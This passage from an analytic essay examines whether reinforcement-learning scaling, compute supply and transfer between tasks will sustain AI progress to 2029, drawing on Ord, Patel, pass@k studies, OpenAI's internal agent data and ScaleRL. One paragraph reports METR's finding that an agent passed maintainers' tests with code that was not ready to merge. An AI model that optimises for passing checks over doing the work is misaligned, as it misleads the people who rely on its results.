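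If that is right, most further gains from compute will have to come from letting models think longer, which customers will have to pay for. Ord expects compute to contribute less to AI progress than it did when labs could turn a larger training budget directly into a better model.

### Objections and Ord's answers

The evidence for the slopes is narrow, because all the RL curves come from OpenAI and use versions of AIME. Ord himself says the straight lines are probably the middle of S-shaped curves, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the slopes may change further along. He had only an indirect argument about other companies. Their base models and reasoning models were roughly level with OpenAI's, so he doubted that any of them was getting notably better returns.

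The comparisons between finished models have a different weakness, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Greenblatt thought the base models of o1 and o3 were not very different, but nobody outside the company knows how much the training data and algorithms improved. RL compute contributed even less than Ord supposed if those improvements account for part of the threefold saving in tokens, but more if GPT-5 had only three times the RL compute of o3. Researchers can separate these causes only by running experiments that vary RL compute alone.

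Critics also questioned Ord's explanation, which connected the poor returns to the small amount of information that RL extracts per unit of compute. A constant inefficiency would move the whole line to the right without making it flatter, so something must get worse as training proceeds. One candidate is rollout length. DeepSeek's rollouts grew roughly linearly during training, from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If the compute per step grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, and 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope. Ord agreed that longer rollouts could be a large part of the explanation.

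If long rollouts cause the problem, labs can limit it by controlling their length, at least for tasks where short attempts are enough. Better data may also help. Labs increased compute before they increased the supply of tasks because compute was cheap at that scale, and returns could improve once spending on both grows together. One critic guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining does for the same gain, while Ord's estimate is three times as many. On the critic's guess, a GPT-sized jump would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times more RL compute instead of a million. Ord's million comes from multiplying two uncertain ratios in the exponent, so modest changes in them change the result enormously.

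Another objection is that extra inference eventually stops helping, and RL lets a model keep benefiting from more of it. GPT-4, for example, would not catch up with GPT-5 even if it had a hundred times as many tokens to think with. Ord accepted this and said it was close to his own point. He thinks RL has mattered mostly because it lets models reason for longer, so the lab has to pay for both the training and the longer reasoning.

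The same critics argued that the next three orders of magnitude of RL compute should bring at least as much benefit as the last three, which was substantial. Log-linear returns imply the same, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. But the time needed to get that benefit depends on how fast compute grows. Three orders of magnitude take one year at tenfold growth every four months, and five years at fourfold growth a year.

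Nor do Ord's slopes mean that labs should stop scaling RL. Let R be a lab's spending on RL and I its spending on inference for a fixed number of queries over the model's life. If a tenfold increase in R adds 15 points and a tenfold increase in I adds 30, an extra dollar buys the same improvement in either place when

15 / R = 30 / I

A lab should then spend half as much on RL as on inference, whatever its total budget. It would increase both together as its budget grew, and RL would supply a third of the gain. Real budgets are more complicated, but even with a poor slope, it is worth raising RL compute about as fast as the budget allows.

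### Whether customers will pay for longer reasoning

Ord's forecast also depends on what users will pay. The critics pointed out that a model that can do longer tasks does more valuable work, so customers should accept a higher price. He replied that many consumers pay about $1 a day and that few would go beyond $10. That leaves room for one tenfold increase in inference per query. After that, inference could grow only as fast as computing became cheaper, which he put at about half an order of magnitude a year. He acknowledged that some industrial users, for example in coding, might pay 100 or 1,000 times as much, but he was skeptical.

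The coding market has since grown far faster than that skepticism would suggest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while demand for coding and agent work was surging. Some of this growth came from new customers rather than higher spending per task, so it does not directly refute Ord. Falling prices have also helped. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Each year, users can therefore buy much longer reasoning for the same money, although the newest and longest runs remain expensive.

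Ord said his main claim was about compute, and that overall progress also depends on algorithms, funding and AI's contribution to research. He expects progress to slow, but he conceded that his closing remark, that the field may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, was stronger than he intended. In the November version he changed "may have lost" to "may be losing".

### How much room is left in late 2026

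If RL compute can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the training budget, its growth depends on the supply of chips. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is slower than in 2023, when sales surged. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock of chips has grown faster, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but the two rates converge if sales keep growing steadily. At 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 30 months.

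The supply of inference has grown faster. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold while its raw capacity for 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents rose more because memory and the links between chips often limit how fast a model can generate tokens, and newer chips have improved on both as well as on arithmetic. An RL run spends much of its time generating rollouts, so the 4.6-fold figure may better reflect growth in the capacity RL can use. But the extra factor of 1.8 depends on better hardware and will recur only if the next chips bring a similar improvement.

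Labs also need this capacity to serve customers, so giving more chips to RL leaves fewer for them. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

The leading labs can still increase their share of the world's chips. Epoch AI measures capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 100,000 at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's stock grows 2.5-fold, their share will rise by a factor of 1.6 each year. Starting from 20%, it would reach 100% in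 mid-2029, and starting from 15%, around the beginning of 2030. Google, Meta and other buyers will want chips too, so the two labs' growth would have to slow sooner unless chip production speeds up.

### Runs below 1e26 FLOP

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 1e26 FLOP, some of them considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that a later clarification said the figure includes post-training and RL. Before McCandlish's statement, outsiders had assumed that frontier training runs were still growing along with the labs' total compute. The largest runs had passed 1e26 FLOP by early 2025, and growth of fourfold a year would have taken them to about 8e26 by late 2026.

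The statement covers most of the models but may leave out the biggest. In a reply on the same page, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov says it allows for larger totals for the Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5. He guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, planned for January 2027, will use about 1.5e27. Anthropic has delayed that run by at least six weeks to spend more time on security and alignment, so voluntary restraint may also slow the growth of compute.

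McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms instead of larger runs and said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 1e26 FLOP in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL consume so much of it.

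A run of that size is small next to Anthropic's total capacity. The company probably had at least a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. At 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform 1e26 operations in about four days. Chips use far less of their peak speed when generating rollouts, but even at 5% the run would take a little over three weeks. The large share of compute that SemiAnalysis assigns to post-training and RL probably includes many experiments and smaller runs as well as the runs that produce released models.

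This weakens the cost argument in its original form. In Ord's table, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the cost of the training run by 5.5, but a lab has room for that if the run uses only a small part of its compute. Anthropic could have made such an increase for its smaller models without buying more chips. It apparently did not, which is consistent with Ord's belief that the returns are poor. Other possible explanations are that tasks and usable rewards were scarcer than chips, or that the same compute was more useful in experiments to improve the algorithms. The 1e26 figure alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and Anthropic has not said how it divides compute between pretraining and RL.

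### Money and power to 2029

Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year, according to the same source. AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so quadrupling compute annually requires slightly more than tripling spending. At that rate, Anthropic's yearly spending would reach about $1.2 trillion in late 2029.

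Industry-wide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's economic output, according to Epoch AI. It already took up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies paying for it, which had been raising their spending by about 70% a year. Once the leading labs use most of the world's AI compute, keeping up fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

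Electricity imposes a similar limit. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier, and expected to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, slower than the earlier tripling. Tripling the power has given OpenAI about four times the compute, because chips also become more efficient. Tripling it each year for two more years would take OpenAI from 12 gigawatts to 108 by the end of 2029. By comparison, all the chips Epoch AI had counted when it published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, would draw just over 10 gigawatts, not including server and building overheads.

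Fourfold yearly growth in the labs' compute therefore looks sustainable through 2027, doubtful in 2028 and very unlikely in 2029 unless AI has transformed the economy by then. Epoch AI does not expect a "wall", because labs would keep adding chips even on a constant budget. If the stock of compute grew 2.6-fold in one year, annual spending on chips then stayed flat, chips kept becoming 30% more cost-effective each year and none were retired, the stock would grow about 1.8-fold in the first year of flat spending, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. A tenfold increase would take between five and six years.

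## The case that gains will stay close to the trained tasks

A third group of forecasters accepts that scores will keep rising, perhaps quickly, but doubts that the improvement will reach most of the work people are paid to do. They think RL mainly teaches a model the tasks it practices. If so, labs have to build tasks and rewards for each kind of work, and most jobs contain too many small, local skills to cover them all by 2029.

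### Patel's argument

The best-known version of this argument is in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). An industry now builds RL environments where models practice tasks such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel is puzzled that people who think human-level AI is close are also excited about this. Patel argues that the practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, since new employees don't rehearse every program they might need. Otherwise, human-level AI isn't close, however many programs the models have rehearsed.

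Patel's main example is a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel doesn't dispute this, but argues that the model would learn what macrophages look like on slides prepared that lab's way. The next lab, or the next small task in the same lab, would need more data and another round of training. A person learns such things from a colleague's explanation and uses a hundred of them a day. Patel concludes that developers can't automate even one job by training in a fixed list of skills.

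He also quotes Beren Millidge, whom he later interviewed for the September 2026 podcast. Millidge observed that labs spend billions of dollars on doctors, PhDs and other experts who write questions and worked answers aimed at particular abilities. He compared this to expert systems, an older kind of AI program in which engineers wrote down specialists' rules by hand. Millidge took this need for expert help as a sign that the models still lacked the core ability to learn, and he moved his forecasts slightly later.

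### Replies to Patel

One reply is that a lab can train a skill once and copy it to every user. If training a skill costs T and teaching it on the job costs c for each of n users, training is cheaper whenever T < nc. Spending millions of dollars to teach browser use could be worthwhile because millions of people need it, whereas the macrophage classifier has one customer. So even a lab whose model could learn on the job would train it in common skills beforehand. The existence of an environment industry is therefore weaker evidence than Patel suggests.

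Patel accepts the point for browsers and terminals, but thinks people underrate how much of most jobs depends on skills specific to a company or situation. The disagreement is about what share of valuable work uses skills common to many customers. He gives no estimate of that share.

Others argue that labs only need to automate AI research, because millions of automated researchers could then work out how models can learn from experience. Patel finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have failed to solve for most of a century. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* replies that the systems would only have to speed up ordinary research. If they wrote all the code and helped interpret experiments, the commenter suggests, 5 to 15 years of remaining work might take one to three.

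The same commenter suggests two ways around the problem. Training in a sufficiently varied set of environments might teach a model to handle new situations in general, using notes it keeps as it works, much as pretraining on varied text produced general knowledge. Alternatively, a large group of AI agents could manage the training by finding out from customers which skills were weak, building environments for those skills, and updating the model. The group might need a thousand times as much practice as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting data, it could still learn a job faster. The second approach would fail for skills that nobody can practice many times in parallel, such as winning a war.

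Patel still expects labs to have made significant progress on learning from experience by 2030 and to earn hundreds of billions of dollars, without having automated all knowledge work. He thinks human-level learning may take another 5 to 10 years. Part of his evidence is already out of date. He wrote that the labs' revenue was four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn, but Anthropic's annualized revenue alone reached $30 billion in early 2026, three orders of magnitude below $30 trillion.

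His two alternatives also leave out the case in between, where training on one skill helps with some others. Researchers can measure how much it helps, and they have tried several ways of doing so.

### Pass@k and the dispute over new abilities

One way is to ask whether RL gives a model new abilities at all, or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k is

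1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, researchers sample n attempts, count the number c that are correct, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one correct attempt.

RL can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at high k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 on the two problems has risen from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its average pass@256 is 96%, compared with 50% after RL.

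Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, they compared open models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions that had gone through RL. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL versions won at k = 1, and the base models caught up and usually passed them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. For one pair of models, the results on the 30 AIME problems of 2024, with 1,024 attempts each, were:

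| | RL model solved | RL model did not solve |
|---|---|---|
| Base model solved | 19 | 4 |
| Base model did not solve | 0 | 7 |

RL had not added a single problem to those the base model could solve, and had lost four.

Some correct answers on AIME could be lucky guesses, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a program guessing at random would hit the right one within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems and found a valid solution in most cases. Guessing can't explain the results in programming, where the code has to pass tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, RL raised the share solved in one try from 23.8% to 28.1%, but with 128 tries the original model solved about 50% and the RL version 42.8%.

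*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, reached a different conclusion after training for longer. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate R1's reasoning, and trained it with RL for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They periodically replaced the reference copy with a newer one to keep the run from stalling. Pass@1 rose by an average of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed on every attempt, however many it was given. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest, and on many mathematics problems pass@k at high k stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found.

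The length of training may explain some of the difference. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 rollouts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success. After a hundred passes over the problem, the chance of at least one success rises to about 80%. A longer run would therefore sometimes find rare solutions, rather than mostly reinforcing what already works as a short run would. But ProRL's model was very small. A larger one might have been able to solve the puzzles already, in which case the same training would only have made it more reliable.

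### Controlled experiments

Researchers can't be sure what an ordinary language model's pretraining text contained, so it is hard to tell a new ability from one the model already had but rarely showed. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided this problem by using chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them on puzzles with GRPO. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was right. The test set had 1,480 puzzles in five difficulty bands.

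RL raised pass@1 at every model size tested. Pass@16 rose for a model with 20 million parameters but stayed nearly flat for larger models, and sometimes fell slightly. For those larger models, extra pretraining often improved pass@16 more than spending the same compute on RL.

Shen and colleagues then sampled 128 lines of reasoning per puzzle to see how the probability of each move had changed. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. The hypothesis that RL just exaggerates existing preferences by the same amount everywhere fit the data only moderately well.

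This helps reconcile the two sides. A model that gives the correct move a 4% chance will rarely play it in one try, but will play it at least once in 16 tries about half the time. If RL makes that move the most likely one, pass@1 improves a lot and pass@16 much less. On other puzzles, RL makes wrong moves more likely, which lowers pass@16. RL also taught the models to consider more alternatives, but they looked hardly any further ahead and still had trouble finding continuations of more than five moves.

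A model can also gain abilities by combining familiar skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model some invented operations on strings of text, then used RL to train it on problems that combined two of them. The model then solved problems that combined more than two. This skill also carried over to a different kind of task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations.

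Even if RL only makes models more reliable, the effect on long tasks can be very large. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that is 95% reliable per step finishes 0.6% of the time. At 99% reliability it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. This improvement would look like a new ability, although the model could already do each step. The pass@k studies suggest that RL depends heavily on what the base model can already do some of the time. But those studies used short problems, while much of the recent progress has been on long ones, so their results don't imply that gains are about to run out.

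### Transfer between domains

Experiments that train a model in one subject and test it in another address Patel's argument more directly. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia put models of 7 and 14 billion parameters through a stage of RL on mathematics alone. The models gained 14.6 and 17.2 points on the 2025 AIME, and 6.8 and 5.8 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Points on different tests aren't directly comparable, but the carryover to programming was clearly substantial.

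Mathematics and programming are closely related, and both are common in pretraining text. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of subjects in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, using 92,000 training examples from six domains. Performance on mathematics, programming and science improved readily when the model was trained with RL on other domains. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a process will do) and questions about tables improved much only when the model was trained on the same domain. They thought the difference came from pretraining, which covers the first three domains far better.

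Together with ProRL, this suggests a version of the third position in which RL in one area helps in others that the base model already knows well. RL can still teach new skills in unfamiliar areas, but the model has to practice them there. If so, training in other areas would probably help little in the macrophage case, since no pretraining text describes how one lab prepares its slides. It would probably help more in law, accounting or medicine, which have large written literatures. But these experiments used small models and short problems with known answers, and transfer may be stronger in models trained on many more kinds of task.

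Comparisons of finished models also suggest that gains stay close to the trained tasks, though they can't isolate the effect of RL. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons on other benchmarks as well as its own. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but they were growing at a similar rate. Weak transfer might therefore appear as a long lag outside programming rather than stagnation, with each area improving as labs start training on it.

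Moving from tests to real work is difficult even within programming. METR (2025) gave an AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent passed the maintainers' automatic tests on 38% of them, but METR's reviewers found none of the passing solutions ready to merge. The code usually did its main job but had poor test coverage, formatting or overall quality. The model had learned to pass tests, as it was trained to do, but not to produce work that was ready to merge. The small sample and early-2025 model make this weak evidence about current systems, but the difference between passing a check and doing the job also matters when interpreting newer results.

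### Success rates inside OpenAI

The largest set of data on real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of November 18 on how its researchers use coding agents. It estimates how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them without any human intervention, and groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

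| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates rose by more than 20 points in seven months. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. The figures overstate the models' improvement if researchers learned to assign the jobs agents do well, and understate it if they gave agents harder jobs over time.

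Success also depended heavily on the type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. Code that serves a frontier model has to fit a large private system and run fast on thousands of chips, which makes it very different from a self-contained exercise. The low success rate may therefore not count against the third position, even though labs train most on programming. The two kinds of task may also differ in length, so the figures don't show how much of the gap comes from training.

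METR also found uneven results on its benchmark. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third and was inconsistent on the rest. A model with an average success rate of 50% may therefore do half the work reliably and be unable to do the other half, which makes it more useful to an employer than a model that fails at random.

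Researchers interviewed at OpenAI still criticized the agents' judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce important pretraining insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

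OpenAI explained in an earlier report, from September, that an AI classifier decides whether each task succeeded and that the success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear. That exclusion probably favors work with a visible result. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so figures from the two reports may not be comparable.

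### Naam's comparison with METR's benchmark

Ramez Naam used these data and Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon to compare two estimates of the task length at which AI agents succeed 80% of the time. For the benchmark-based estimate, he converted a model's ECI score into the time horizon that METR would be expected to find for it. The internal estimate was for agents working inside the company. He found that the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

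OpenAI's October figures give a result close to his. METR's success curve can be rearranged as (t/h)^β = (1 − P)/P, where t is task length, P is the success rate and h is the 50% horizon. With each band represented by its geometric midpoint, 2.83 or 5.66 hours, (1 − P)/P is 1.17 for the shorter tasks and 1.86 for the longer ones. Doubling the length therefore multiplies it by 1.58, so 2^β = 1.58 and β = 0.66. This gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon, h × 0.25^(1/β), of about 16 minutes. Naam's comparison for September 1 implies a slightly lower 80% horizon, about 12 minutes, because it puts a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 133 times OpenAI's. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is roughly nine hours.

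The trouble is that 16 minutes lies far outside the range of the data, which starts at two hours. The answer depends on the slope of the curve, and small changes in the slope make a huge difference. If the two-to-four-hour rate stays at 46% and the rate for longer tasks changes by five points either way:

| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.4 hours | 36 minutes |
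| 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 40% | 1.8 hours | 2 minutes |

Doing better on long tasks flattens the fitted curve, which shortens the 80% horizon. Any estimate based on these two bands is therefore very fragile. METR similarly warns that horizons calculated from overall success rates can be badly wrong when they are far from a benchmark's typical task length. Success rates for tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would give a much more reliable estimate.

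Comparing success rates on tasks that take two to four hours avoids this extrapolation. A model with an 80% horizon of nine hours should succeed on these tasks more than 80% of the time, but OpenAI's agents succeeded 46% of the time. So there is a real gap to explain, even if the factor of 33 is unreliable.

Much of the discrepancy could come from how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR's tasks need little background knowledge, and it times people who are new to them. OpenAI's estimates are presumably for researchers who know the company's code. METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve the same issues. If the same factors applied at OpenAI, a task that takes an insider 2.83 hours would take a newcomer between 14 and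 51 hours. With β set to 1, a model with an 80% horizon of nine hours would succeed on 72% of 14-hour tasks and 41% of 51-hour tasks. The observed 46% falls inside that range. The factors come from only a few issues, but they show that both measurements could be roughly right.

Impossible requests explain less of the gap. If one in ten requests at OpenAI were impossible, refitting the curve to the others would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26, and if one in five were, to 44. But ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts raises METR's horizons by 28 to 47%, which would widen the gap slightly.

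The two quantities are therefore not directly comparable, and the factor of 33 doesn't measure how much ability is lost between training and real work. It does show that a benchmark horizon is misleading when taken literally. An employer who hears that a model can do nine-hour tasks will imagine nine hours of an experienced employee's work, which the model is far from being able to do.

Naam's other claim, that the internal horizon is growing much more slowly than the benchmark one, matters more for a forecast to 2029. Fitting the same curve to OpenAI's March and October figures gives:

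| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon barely moved, and at that rate it would take about 19 months to double. The 50% horizon, which lies much closer to the measured tasks, doubled about every five months, compared with 3.6 months for the latest reported trend on METR's tasks. If both trends continued for three years, the benchmark horizon would grow about a thousandfold and the internal one about 150-fold, a large difference of the sort that weak transfer would produce. But this comparison rests on two months of data from one company, whose researchers were changing what they delegated during that time. Even 150-fold growth would take agents from a couple of hours of an insider's work to about two months.

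## What experiments show about returns to more RL compute

Several research groups have measured the effect of RL compute in controlled experiments, with the base model, algorithm and training tasks under the researchers' control. The experiments mostly use small open models and mathematics problems, so they are better evidence of how returns change as compute grows than of how large the returns would be at a frontier lab.

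### The S-curve in ScaleRL

The largest set of experiments produced ScaleRL, a training recipe that Khatri and colleagues developed mainly at Meta, using more than 400,000 hours of time on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and kept 1,000 others for testing. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times. Its average pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

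R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here C is RL compute in GPU-hours and R(C) is the pass rate after that much training. R0 is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R0 to A. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises. B and Cmid together describe efficiency, since they determine how much compute the model needs to get close to the ceiling but not how high the ceiling is.

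The fitted values for the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and Cmid = 10,909. If the model starts at a pass rate of 25%, the fitted curve gives 61.7% at 50,000 GPU-hours (0.25 + 0.395/1.075, where 1.075 is 1 + (10,909/50,000)^1.70). It gives 63.6% at 100,000 GPU-hours and would give 64.5% at a million. Doubling the run from 50,000 GPU-hours therefore adds about 2 points, and the next tenfold increase adds less than one.

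Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to forecast the rest of the run, which it did closely. The first half of the run gave a ceiling of 0.645 and the whole run gave 0.655. This difference means little, because three repeats of a smaller run had shown that such estimates vary by up to about 0.02. A similar forecast for Llama-4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token, held from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. These are good results, but they cover only a doubling and a near-tripling of compute, and a forecast to 2029 has to cover at least a tenfold increase and perhaps a hundredfold one.

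### What raises the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the whole training setup:

| Setup | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer limit on rollouts (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches (2,048 rollouts per step instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

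Longer rollouts and larger batches slow early progress but raise the final level. If both runs start at 25%, the fitted curves put the standard setup 21 points ahead of the longer-rollout setup at 5,000 GPU-hours and slightly behind it at 50,000. A lab choosing between them from short experiments would pick the setup with the lower final level. Scout had the highest ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

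Some software details mattered just as much. In most RL systems, one program generates the rollouts and another updates the model, and they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. GRPO-style methods depend on the ratio between those probabilities, so small mismatches distort the update. Computing the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe. Replacing the rule that clips the ratio also raised the ceiling considerably. Other choices, such as how to normalize the advantages, mostly affected efficiency.

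After combining the best options, Khatri and colleagues undid them one at a time. Each time, the ceiling stayed within the margin of error and only the speed changed. The improvements apparently overlap, so one good choice can make up for the lack of another.

A lab whose RL run is near its performance ceiling can get further with a bigger model, longer rollouts or a better algorithm, so a plateau in one run doesn't necessarily mean that RL has stopped producing gains. The first two changes also use more compute per step, so a larger budget still helps unless the lab only uses it to prolong the old run.

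Gains on the test problems also did not always carry over to other benchmarks. In runs with small batches, the pass rate kept rising on the test problems, which resembled the training problems, while scores on outside benchmarks stalled.

### Model size and repeated problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, examined model size more systematically. They ran GRPO on seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 50,000 mathematics problems. Instead of the pass rate, they tracked the failure rate L on 500 held-out problems, which fell roughly as a power of compute:

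log L = −k log C + E

E is a constant for each model, and k measures how fast the model learns. If k is 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the failure rate by 10^−0.1, or 0.79. A model that fails on 50% of problems would fail on 40% after one tenfold increase and 32% after two. Each gain is smaller than the last, but under this law the success rate keeps rising toward 100%.

Larger models learned more from each unit of compute and from each problem. The relationship between k and the number of parameters N was

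k = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

so k approaches a limit, Kmax, as models grow, and reaches half of it when N equals N0. A fit to the models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted the 72-billion model's learning speed well. By then the advantage of size was leveling off. On small budgets the 32-billion model was actually ahead of the 72-billion one, because its steps were cheaper and it could take more of them.

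To test what happens when problems are scarce, Tan and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models on the same total number of examples but with fewer distinct problems, repeated more often. Repeating problems up to 25 times made almost no difference. Performance declined somewhat beyond that, and with 100 repetitions the models clearly overfitted, meaning they learned the training problems at the expense of performance on new ones.

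In the reuse experiments, repeating questions 25 times did no harm, which is encouraging for labs that are short of tasks. R1-Zero was trained on about 333,000 questions, counting repeats. If 25 repetitions were harmless there too, about 13,000 distinct questions would have been enough. But the reuse experiments lasted only about 100 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. Over a long run, a model may learn to solve most of a small set of questions every time, which would leave it little to learn from.

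The gains carried over to other mathematics tests, but programming and science scores barely improved, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Nvidia's AceReason-Nemotron models gained much more in programming from training on mathematics, so transfer seems to vary a lot between models and training runs.

### How to spend a fixed number of rollouts

A lab can spend its rollouts on more problems per step, more attempts at each problem, or more steps. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this choice with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and about 120,000 hours of H200 chip time. They wrote the budget as

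C = Bp × n × M

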